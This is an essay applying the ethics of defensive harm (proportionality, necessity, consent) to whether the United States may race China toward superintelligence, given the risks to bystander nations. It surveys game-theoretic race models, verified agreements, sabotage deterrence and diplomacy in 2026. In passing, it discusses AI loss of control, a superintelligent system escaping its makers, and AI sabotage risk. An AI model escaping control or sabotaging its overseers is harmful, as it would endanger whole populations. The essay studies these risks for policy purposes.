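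One reason to hesitate before using a ratio of 1 is that the civilians in McMahan's example actually receive their economic gains. If racing ended in extinction, the Belizeans would die without receiving any benefit, even if their expected benefits had matched their expected harms beforehand. That earlier balance may be enough, since a patient who dies in an operation doesn't benefit from it either, and we don't usually say that the surgeon wronged him.

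But the surgeon asked the patient first. We normally think a person should decide whether to run a risk for his own good. Nobody has asked the Belizeans, and they could not each decide separately, because a race protects or endangers all of them at once. A state that relies on the lower ratio is therefore acting like a surgeon who operates without consent because he thinks the odds are good. Some operations without consent are permissible, as when a patient arrives unconscious, but Belize has a government that could give or refuse consent.

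### May a state count a benefit that people refuse?

Suppose Belize answers that it would rather take its chances with China than have the United States race on its behalf. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, defends what the Encyclopedia calls the Proportionate Consent Requirement. Under this principle, if a person validly refuses to be defended, a defender may not count the benefit to that person when judging whether the defence is proportionate.

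A case called Elevator shows how the principle works. Aggressor is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people in it. Rescuer can save them by throwing a grenade that will kill Aggressor, but the blast will also kill Bystander. Suppose saving five people would justify the death of one bystander, but saving four would not. If four of the five tell Rescuer not to intervene, he may count only the benefit to the fifth, which isn't enough, so he may not throw the grenade.

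In Abuse, by contrast, a man is beating his five adult children, four of whom refuse help. A neighbour may still use force against him, because no bystander is in danger and protecting the one child who wants help is a good enough reason. On Parry's view, refusals affect what a defender may do to innocent people only when the justification for harming them depends on the benefit to the refusers.

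Without those benefits, a racing state could justify much less added risk. Suppose that countries with 3 billion people refused American protection. Those people would still count among the people at risk, because refusing protection doesn't mean agreeing to be killed, but the state could count only 3.84 billion people as protected. With a ratio of 5, the permitted added risk would fall from about 1.3% to 0.7%. If every bystander nation refused, the permitted risk would fall back to 0.06%.

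The main objection is that a few people could veto the defence of many. If only one person in the lift refuses, the other four want Rescuer to act and he must let them die. Letting a minority stop the defence of a majority seems even worse than letting a majority stop the defence of a minority. One reply is that Rescuer must let the four die because saving four people was never enough to justify killing Bystander, and the fifth person's refusal means that there are only four to save on terms they accept. Bystander might reasonably agree. But someone who thinks the fifth person's life is just as valuable whether or not she wants a rescue will still find the result strange. Seth Lazar's work suggests an argument of this kind, that anyone may act to preserve the value of a person's life, whatever that person thinks about it.

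The objection seems weaker for racing than in Elevator. In Elevator, the people who refuse are safe from the grenade, so their refusal spares a stranger at the cost of their own lives. But a country that refuses American racing is itself endangered by that racing. It would be odd for the United States to tell Belize that Belize must accept a risk of death because of a benefit it doesn't want.

The principle is harder to apply to countries than to people in a lift. A prime minister can refuse on behalf of Belize, but some Belizeans may disagree, and on Parry's view their benefits should be excluded only if they themselves refuse. A government might also refuse because China had threatened it, which would make the refusal invalid. A defender may normally protect people who haven't said anything, so the racing state can count countries as protected until they object. The delegations that asked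 at the United Nations who bears the risks of AI were not clearly refusing anything.

Refusals might also matter when most countries consent. Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other Defense, and Consent* that even if enough people have consented to make a humanitarian war permissible, the refusal of others can restrict how soldiers may fight it. By analogy, a racing state with the support of most bystander nations might still have to avoid methods that put the dissenters at particular risk.

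### What the estimates of AI risk measure

To use the formula, a state needs to know the added risk, and published estimates mostly measure something else.

In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cited in October 2026, about 40% of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The surveyed researchers' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at about 0.4%. AI has become far more capable since then, so these figures may not reflect what the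 same people would say now.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, doesn't settle on a probability of losing control of AI, because experts disagree so much about it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts the company's own models by dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a rating may be a good reason to restrict a model, but it isn't a probability of disaster. In 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that its current models would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage to be very low but not negligible. That judgment covered only one company's existing models, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

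None of these surveys measures how much risk racing adds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may think that racing accounts for nearly all of that risk, or that the risk would be almost as high if everyone went slowly. To measure the added risk, surveyors would need to ask each expert for two estimates, one if the United States races and one if it holds back.

The existing estimates still help a little. If the risk is 5% when the United States races, racing would exceed the 0.06% limit if it accounted for more than about one-eightieth of that risk, and the 1.3% limit if it accounted for more than about a quarter. If the superforecasters were right, racing would have to account for about a sixth of the total risk to exceed the lower limit, and it could never exceed the higher one. So someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everybody can consistently find racing proportionate,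 provided the danger of domination is as large as the example assumes. Someone who accepts the 5% figure needs much better evidence that racing makes little difference.

### Racing to the Precipice

Theorists have used simple models to study how competition affects the danger. An early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams of developers, not states, each trying to build the first powerful AI.

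In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

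Take two teams that know each other's skill. The leader is ahead by some margin, *lead*, and chooses a safety level *s*. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *lead*, and its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *lead*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). So it will cut corners whenever *s* is greater than *lead* ÷ *e*. To stay in front, the leader must therefore choose:

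safety = *lead* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so disaster is 50% likely. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.1 and disaster becomes 90% likely. The units of skill are arbitrary, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but the model shows why people who regard defeat as no better than extinction are dangerous competitors. It also shows why a big lead is valuable, since a leader whose lead is as large as the enmity can take every precaution and still win.

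Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead. The model has no bystanders, so the teams compare only their own gains and losses. If they cared about people outside the race, disaster would be much worse for them than defeat, and they would behave as if the enmity between them were lower.

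In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two competing states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. As in the earlier model, enmity either has no effect or increases the danger. They note that such races lead governments to risk the lives of people in neutral countries as well as their own.

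Stafford and colleagues find that the effect of a lead on shared danger depends on how hostile the two states are and how far behind the laggard is. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope of winning, the laggard doesn't take great risks, and the danger is lower than it would be if the laggard caught up. When the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning, so the danger falls if it catches up. Making a technology safer can also backfire, because states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it.

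### If a safe lead lowers the risk

Advocates of racing can deny that it adds any risk. Aschenbrenner argues that the world should expect an all-out Chinese effort eventually, so holding back would not lead to a slow, careful transition to superintelligence and might leave the United States in a close race with a less careful rival. He thinks China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished system, and then use AI to improve AI faster than the Americans would dare to.

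He expects the difficult part to be keeping control of AI that is much more capable than its makers. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or devote a large fraction of their computing power to safety research. A two-month lead would be too short for this, but a state with a two-year lead could use some of it. Once China saw that it would lose, the United States could promise to stay out of its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China agreed to safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He cites the precedent of nuclear energy, where the United States helped other countries with peaceful uses in exchange for a system that limited the spread of weapons.

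If this is right, racing helps the Belizeans twice, by protecting them from Chinese domination and by making them less likely to die. Because the added risk is negative, the racing state doesn't need to argue about how bad domination would be. The argument also fits McMahan's comparison of a defensive act with doing nothing, because preventing disasters that China would otherwise cause counts as one of the goods an American lead achieves. Armstrong's model supports the central claim, since a leader with a big enough margin can be safe and still win.

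It matters a great deal, though, how likely racing is to produce a big lead. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the chance of catastrophe is 3% if the United States holds back, 1% if it gets a comfortable lead and 8% if it races and ends up in a close contest. Racing then lowers the risk only if:

(1% × chance of a comfortable lead) + (8% × chance of a close contest) < 3%

This requires the chance of a comfortable lead to be above about 71%. If it were 60%, racing would raise the risk from 3% to 3.8%, and the added 0.8 points would be within the 1.3% limit but far above the 0.06% limit. Aschenbrenner himself insists that a close race is the most dangerous situation, which makes the argument more sensitive to this probability, because the more dangerous a close race is, the surer a state must be of avoiding one before it starts racing.

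The results from Stafford and colleagues add a complication. A state seeking a two-year lead will probably have a two-month lead first, which may be when a hostile and capable rival takes the greatest risks. A state that only needs to keep a comfortable lead has a better case than one that must pull away from a close competitor.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China won't start a preventive war while it can still hope to win, and that the United States could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They add that an American monopoly might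 help a dictator take power in the United States, which would bring about the danger Aschenbrenner hopes to prevent. He wrote in June 2024, before that administration took office, but his plan depends on whichever government is in power at the critical moment slowing down.

Racing might be disproportionate even if it lowers a bystander country's total risk. Suppose it cuts the risk that a Chinese system will kill the Belizeans by 2.5 percentage points and adds 1 point of risk that an American system will kill them. They would be 1.5 points safer, but the United States would be creating the added risk itself. If it had to prevent five times as much risk as it creates, it would need to cut the Chinese risk by 5 points. That seems too strict. The Belizeans bear the added risk and also gain the safety, so this looks like the clearest case for a lower ratio, and it would be perverse to protect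 their rights by making them more likely to die.

The lower ratio was easier to accept when the people at risk had some say. A racing government could give them a say by announcing how large a lead it wants and how much of that lead it will use for safety, and by letting other countries check whether it does. If it won't commit to slowing down once it is ahead, the Belizeans have little reason to believe its lead would make them safer.

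## Is racing necessary?

Even if the danger from a rival outweighed the risk that racing imposes on bystander nations, the necessity requirement would still oblige a defending state to show that it had no morally better way of averting the danger. Aschenbrenner tries to meet this requirement by arguing that a treaty with China wouldn't hold. But a state has alternatives to racing besides a treaty, and an alternative can be morally better than racing without being certain to work.

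### How to compare the options

The least morally bad way to avert a threat isn't always the one that does the least harm. In Ledge, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victim can escape Villain by pushing him off a ledge, which will break Villain's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. Victim seems to be allowed to push, even though a broken leg is the worse injury. Lazar and McMahan explain this by giving less weight to Villain's injury, because he is liable to be harmed. A bystander's injury counts in full, so if pushing Villain would also break the leg of a hiker below, Victim ought to jump.

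Whether harm is necessary also depends on the chances of success. Suppose that in Murder, Victim has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he kills Attacker and a 0.1 chance if he only breaks Attacker's arm. Most people would say that killing is necessary. If breaking the arm gave him a 0.7 chance, perhaps killing wouldn't be necessary. So a defender may have to accept somewhat worse odds to spare even his attacker, and presumably he should accept a bigger drop to spare a bystander.

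This makes the test for racing stricter. On the invented figures used earlier, racing cut the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points, and a state protecting everyone outside China could impose an added risk of about 1.3%. Now suppose some alternative would cut that chance by 15 points without endangering anyone. Racing would then gain only 5 points more than the alternative, and the risk it could justify would fall by three quarters:

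0.05 × 0.3 × 6,840,000,000 ÷ 32,500,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

For a state protecting only Americans, the limit would fall to about one chance in 6,400. Advocates of racing therefore can't just point out that the alternative might fail, because racing might fail too.

A less harmful alternative must also be available to make racing unnecessary. If only a karate expert could knock Attacker out harmlessly, Victim needn't try, and he can't be blamed for not using a trapdoor he has no reason to know about. A treaty is a harder case because a state can't sign one alone. But it can propose one and offer to let inspectors in, and the chance that its rival will accept should count when judging whether racing is necessary.

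Kieran Oberman argues that a defender should consider other ways of doing as much good, as well as other ways of stopping the same threat. He infers this from a case called Trolley Choice, in which two trolleys are each heading for five people and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, while diverting the second would kill nobody. She shouldn't divert the first, even though that is the only way to save those particular five. Similarly, if the computing power that a state uses for racing could protect as many people from some other danger, such as a pandemic, racing might be unnecessary even if nothing else would stop China. This matters only if the state can't do both, and a rich government can usually pay for both.

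### An agreement with inspections

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants the premises of the argument for racing. It assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. It concludes that a state which believed this should fear winning the race.

The first danger they discuss is war. If an American superintelligence could destroy China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if China hadn't noticed what was at stake, couldn't see how far the Americans had got, or expected to win. In the first case there would be no need to race. The second is unlikely, because such a project needs enormous datacentres, which are hard to hide. In the third case the race would be close, leaving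 no spare time for safety. Chinese spying makes things worse for the United States whether or not it works, because China can keep up if it steals American research and has a stronger reason to attack if it can't.

Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped. To give its owner such a lead, it would have to improve so fast that rivals couldn't catch up, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could pull ahead gradually, because its rivals would see this coming and intervene, and because slow advances usually spread across borders. The last danger is tyranny at home, since whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese.

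Advocates of racing often accept that a race is dangerous but treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back:

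Value of restraint = 10*p*

Value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Even inspections that are far from perfect could give a state that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. Someone who fears permanent subjugation might value being left behind at −50 instead of 0, and restraint would be better only if *p* were above about 86%. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman would answer that winning can't be worth so much, because the winner also faces war, loss of control and tyranny. But that answer requires those dangers to be large, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

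Inspections have often been the obstacle to arms control. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that a state that proves its compliance to a rival may reveal enough to endanger itself. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out a treaty covering all military AI, because military and civilian uses look alike. A superintelligence project should be easier to identify because of its size, and until it is finished nothing else in the economy depends on it. They admit that inspectors would struggle if developers could spread the work over many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run. So an agreement might only delay the danger, but the delay would give researchers more time to work on safety.

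A verified agreement would probably help the Belizeans more than any other option, because it would reduce the danger from both American and Chinese systems. Enforcing it could still harm bystanders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, and that datacentre might be in a country that had no part in the race. Katzke and Futerman think fear of war might be enough to enforce an agreement once political leaders understood the dangers. But Trump has called the threat a hoax, so that understanding isn't guaranteed.

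In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion without granting that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They argue that racing has greater downsides than its advocates think and that winning may bring smaller benefits. The main benefit claimed for racing is that it stops an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, but they argue that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could also do this with much less catastrophic risk. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. This is a stronger conclusion than Belize needs, because racing could be in the American interest and still fail the necessity test once the risk to other countries is counted.

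### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, gives a more detailed model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its system causes a catastrophe for both. A pausing state takes every precaution and runs no such risk. It can still win, so pausing here is closer to proceeding carefully than to stopping.

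The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and Roussel and colleagues warn that those surveys are very uncertain. Four other quantities decide what each state should do:

- the gap in capability between the states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence
- the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

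The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. It gives the cost of losing control above which pausing becomes the better choice.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

If the cost is below the first threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it expects the other to, which they call Trust. Above the second, both pause whatever they expect the other to do, which they call Safe Harmony. If one state is well ahead, there is a fourth possibility, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the other races.

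If a government thought losing control would be ten times as bad as a safe victory would be good, it would pause in every row of the table, whatever its rival did. That doesn't seem an extreme weight to give human extinction. More uncertainty also favors pausing, because it makes racing less likely to bring victory.

The simplified model has only two states, each of which chooses once, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues suspect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. They also treat states as single rational agents, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years. Finally, they count only the harm that losing control would do to the two competitors. Including deaths in bystander nations would make pausing the better choice in more cases.

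Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI and the founding of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and US policy has since moved in the opposite direction. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, which meant losing most of the federal staff who worked on AI.

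### Slowing down alone

Roussel and colleagues' formulas can also show what the United States might lose by pausing when China doesn't. With a moderate American lead (a capability gap of 0.3, with uncertainty of 0.2), the United States wins 82% of the time if both states race and 68% of the time if it pauses alone. Pausing alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 5% and raises the chance that China wins safely from about 16% to 27%.

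Pausing would cut a Belizean's risk of death by 10 percentage points and raise the risk of Chinese domination by 12. If domination is 0.3 times as bad as death, the added risk of domination is as bad as about 3.5 points of risk of death, so Belize is much better off with a pause. Americans are better off too, unless they think domination is at least 87% as bad as death. Even if 15% exaggerates the danger of racing, as critics might say, the trade-off stays about the same, because in this model a smaller risk also brings a smaller gain in speed.

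A real state may not know how far ahead it is. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe that it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Both could be right, because a country can be behind in chips and close in models. If Bessent is right about the chips, the United States has some time to work on safety.

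A state can take some precautions without leading the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. While competing with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, the United States gave it information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This presumably made bystanders safer too.

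Even if a state must race, the necessity test still applies to how it races. If the state could share its safety research or let outsiders test its models without falling behind, it has no excuse for endangering a bystander such as Belize by refusing.

### Defensive technology and sabotage

States could also meet the threat by making a rival's lead less useful. They could use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, prepare vaccines or protect their nuclear forces. Much of this would help bystander nations directly, since a hospital in Belize City could install the same software repairs as one in Boston. But defences good enough against today's AI might fail against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether and how states can tilt the balance towards defenders. Some defensive work also has offensive uses, because a program that finds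 software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

Another option is to make it harder for the rival to get chips. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through datacentres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rivalry thus harms third countries, though losing some chips is a much smaller harm than a runaway AI. China threatened countermeasures, so the restrictions could also make an agreement harder to reach.

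Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for deterrence by sabotage. If it works, nobody gains a decisive advantage and both sides slow down. The effect on bystanders depends on the method of sabotage. Corrupting a training run might harm nobody, while a missile strike on a foreign datacentre would kill local people.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop an AI project, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders might still risk war, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race to advanced AI in which countries that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

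MAIM requires each side to watch the other closely enough to know when to sabotage its AI project. If they can do that, they can probably also check whether the other is keeping an agreement, which would be safer for everybody. Sabotage has the advantage of not needing the rival's consent. But if sabotage is easy, the case for racing is weaker too, because China could wreck the American project. The United States would then be endangering Belize without achieving the purpose of the race, so the harm wouldn't be necessary. Racing makes most sense for a state that can protect its own project but can't sabotage its rival's, and few states will be sure that they are in that position.

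### Could going faster make the world more stable?

In *Racing toward clarity*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that accelerating the development of AGI (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people) could enhance strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her, among others, for the idea that AGI might help governments monitor arms control agreements and avoid the misjudgements that lead to war. One could also argue that a quick race would shorten the period in which neither side knows who is ahead.

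If Kreps is right, racing would protect Belizeans from one of the ways it might otherwise kill them, and any estimate of added risk should account for that. But an AI that monitors treaties would be just as useful if it arrived two years later, after proper testing. To show that racing is necessary, an advocate has to explain why the world needs such a system sooner and why a narrower program couldn't do the monitoring.

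Rendall and colleagues also think a race would create more uncertainty than it removed. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, tests of the systems' abilities are often wrong, and a state might enter a crisis not knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. An AI adviser might also lack the human judgement needed in such a crisis. The strategist Kenneth Payne suggests that a system programmed to assume everybody acts rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

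### What was available in 2026

In 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start talks between their governments on AI.

At a second summit, in Washington that September, the United States and China added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell the other side. As the two governments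 describe it, the channel runs only between them. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital in Belize City, the agreement wouldn't require anyone to notify Belize.

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he thought would constrain it. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence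 against dangerous Chinese models.

These agreements show that the two governments can bargain over AI, but none limits how fast either side may develop it. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China has also asked for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. That would give bystander nations more of a voice, but the request is not an offer to pause development.

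The American companies were more willing to slow down than their government. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. A New York Times headline cited by Rendall and colleagues summarised his view as "a smart president is all that's needed" to rein in AI.

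A treaty limiting superintelligence was not ready to sign in late 2026, and nobody can be sure that China would have accepted one. But the US government could have put outside evaluators in every leading American AI company without China's agreement, and it could have offered to negotiate limits. A government that hasn't tried either can't say with much confidence that racing is its only option.

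### Throwing away the Taser

A government could refuse to negotiate for years, until its rival was months from success, and then say truthfully that it was too late for anything but a race. In a similar case called Damage, Victim can stop a murderous Villain with a Taser or a gun. He destroys the Taser, so he can now survive only by shooting Villain dead, but he still seems to have failed the necessity test.

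Daniel Schwartz thinks Victim may shoot anyway. He calls Victim's violence excessive, because it does more harm than necessary but saves a life, and Villain's violence wanton, because it achieves nothing valuable. He argues that excessive harm is generally less bad than wanton harm, so killing Villain is the lesser evil. Jonas Haeg doubts this distinction. He points out that a passer-by has no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. Victim could also kill several villains to save himself, which could hardly be the lesser evil.

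Haeg prefers to distinguish two standards of necessity. The ahistorical standard, for defence against culpable attackers, considers only the options the defender has now. The historical standard, for defence against people who aren't to blame for the threat they pose, also considers options the defender gave up earlier. Defence that fails the historical standard is harder to justify but not always wrong.

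Neither writer discusses bystanders here, but their views can be extended to cover them. Schwartz's argument doesn't help a racing state, because the Belizeans aren't threatening anyone with wanton harm. Haeg's historical standard seems to fit them well. If a defender's past choices count in favour of a blameless attacker, they should count at least as much in favour of people who aren't attacking. A state that had thrown away its safer options would therefore need a stronger justification for endangering Belize. One could express this by raising the required ratio of benefit to harm from 5 to 10, which would halve every risk permitted under the lower ratio.

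This seems better than forbidding the state to defend itself, since the Americans who would suffer from Chinese domination include children who had no part in refusing to negotiate. A state also doesn't have to keep every option open regardless of the burden. The verdict on Victim becomes less plausible as the Taser becomes harder to keep. Employing negotiators and safety experts costs little, but stopping all AI development for years while a rival carried on might be a great sacrifice. A new president might also say that his predecessor destroyed the Taser. That would reduce his personal blame, but states inherit their predecessors' debts and treaties, and it is hard to see why Belize should bear the harm because the United States elected a new president.

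### When each side has provoked the other

A state might also have brought the threat on itself. In a hypothetical case called Provoke, Enemy wants to punch Rival, so he insults Rival's mother, hoping Rival will attack him. Rival gets ready to throw a punch, and Enemy can stop him only by punching first. Kimberly Ferzan thinks that Rival may not punch Enemy, but that Enemy may not defend himself either, because he engineered the situation. In her view, Enemy loses his right of defence only against the harm he predicted, so he could still resist if Rival pulled out a knife.

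Lisa Hecht objects that Ferzan's view treats insults more harshly than violence. Under that view, a man who foresees that his insult will provoke a lethal attack may not defend himself, but a man who throws a punch and meets the same lethal response may, even though he has done something worse.

Haeg thinks the loss of self-control matters more than the plan. Enemy's right of defence is weaker only if he could reasonably have foreseen that his insults would make Rival lose control. In that case, Enemy owes Rival some protection from the results.

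Suppose American talk of dominance leads China to race, and Washington then cites Chinese racing as its reason to race. On Ferzan's view, this is like Provoke only if American officials wanted China to race so that they would have an excuse. Perhaps a company that wanted subsidies would hope for that, but there is little reason to think the American government does. Haeg's account also fits poorly, because governments usually respond to a rival's programme after months of planning, and more from fear than from rage. So neither account shows that the United States would lose its right of defence against China.

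If American policy provokes China to race, that racing counts towards the added risk to Belize, even if nobody in Washington meant to provoke it.

Each government can blame the other for starting the race. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of China's Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A Chinese official could answer that American chip controls came first, or quote Amodei's earlier 2024 essay, which wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think such statements gave China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. It may be impossible to say who provoked whom, and both sides may sincerely believe they are the defender.

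In a trust dilemma, both competitors may be right that they have to race, because each does better by continuing if it expects the other to continue. They are like two neighbours shooting at each other across a street while stray bullets go through the windows of a family next door. Each man would stop if the other did, and each can truthfully say that he would be killed if he stopped alone. But the family can reply that the two of them could stop together.

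Necessity must depend on what the two men could do together as well as what each could do alone. Otherwise both would pass the test and the family would have no complaint against either, which can't be right. Each man could at least shout that he will put down his gun if the other does, and agree to let someone check. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar offer between states, in which one credibly promises to hold back if its rival does. A state racing against another self-described defender should make that offer before telling Belize that it had no choice. Reports of the Shenzhen summit mention no such offer from either side.

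## May a state give its own citizens' lives extra weight?

The proportionality formula counted an American life and a Belizean life equally. Few governments think that way. They spend far more on hospitals for their own citizens than on hospitals abroad, and most voters would be alarmed if they didn't. A defending state might argue that it owes its own people more than it owes strangers, and that it may therefore impose a risk on Belize that a neutral judge would reject.

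Philosophers who argue that a state may give its own citizens' lives extra weight usually start with individuals. They say that each person has an agent-relative prerogative to favour herself and people close to her, meaning one that depends on who is acting. A mother has a reason to save her son first that a stranger beside her doesn't share.

### From refusing help to doing harm

The idea began as an explanation of why morality doesn't ask us to give away everything we have. Most people think you may keep your second kidney even if somebody else needs it more. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler explained such permissions by saying that you may give your own life more weight than an impartial observer would. Shelly Kagan raised a difficulty, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If your interests count for more when you decide whether to help a stranger, it is hard to see why they shouldn't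 also count for more when you decide whether to harm him. Harming may be worse than failing to help, so you would need more at stake to justify it, but sometimes the stakes would be high enough.

Kagan meant this as an objection to prerogatives, but several writers on self-defence accepted the conclusion. Nancy Davis, among the first, argued in 1984 that you may kill an innocent person who threatens you because you may value your own life above hers. Jonathan Quong treats the prerogative as a separate justification for harming people, alongside liability and the lesser evil.

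This view is attractive because it allows you to shoot someone whom the wind has blown down a well towards you, without claiming that she has lost any rights. It also implies that she may shoot you first if she can, because her life matters as much to her as yours does to you. Likewise, if Americans may favour themselves, so may the Chinese, and Belizeans would bear the risks that both impose.

In *On Killing Threats as a Means*, Andrew Ross says that even if the special value of my life lets me ignore people in need, it may not let me kill innocent people. He quotes Quong's admission that the permission to kill seems "stronger and more controversial" than the permission to avoid a risky rescue.

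### A mother and a meteor

Seth Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), appeals to duties instead of self-interest. He thinks that valuable relationships, such as those between parents and children, friends, or soldiers who fight together, give us associative duties, which we owe to particular people because of those relationships. Lazar thinks these duties can override a serious duty not to harm a stranger, which many philosophers who accept associative duties deny.

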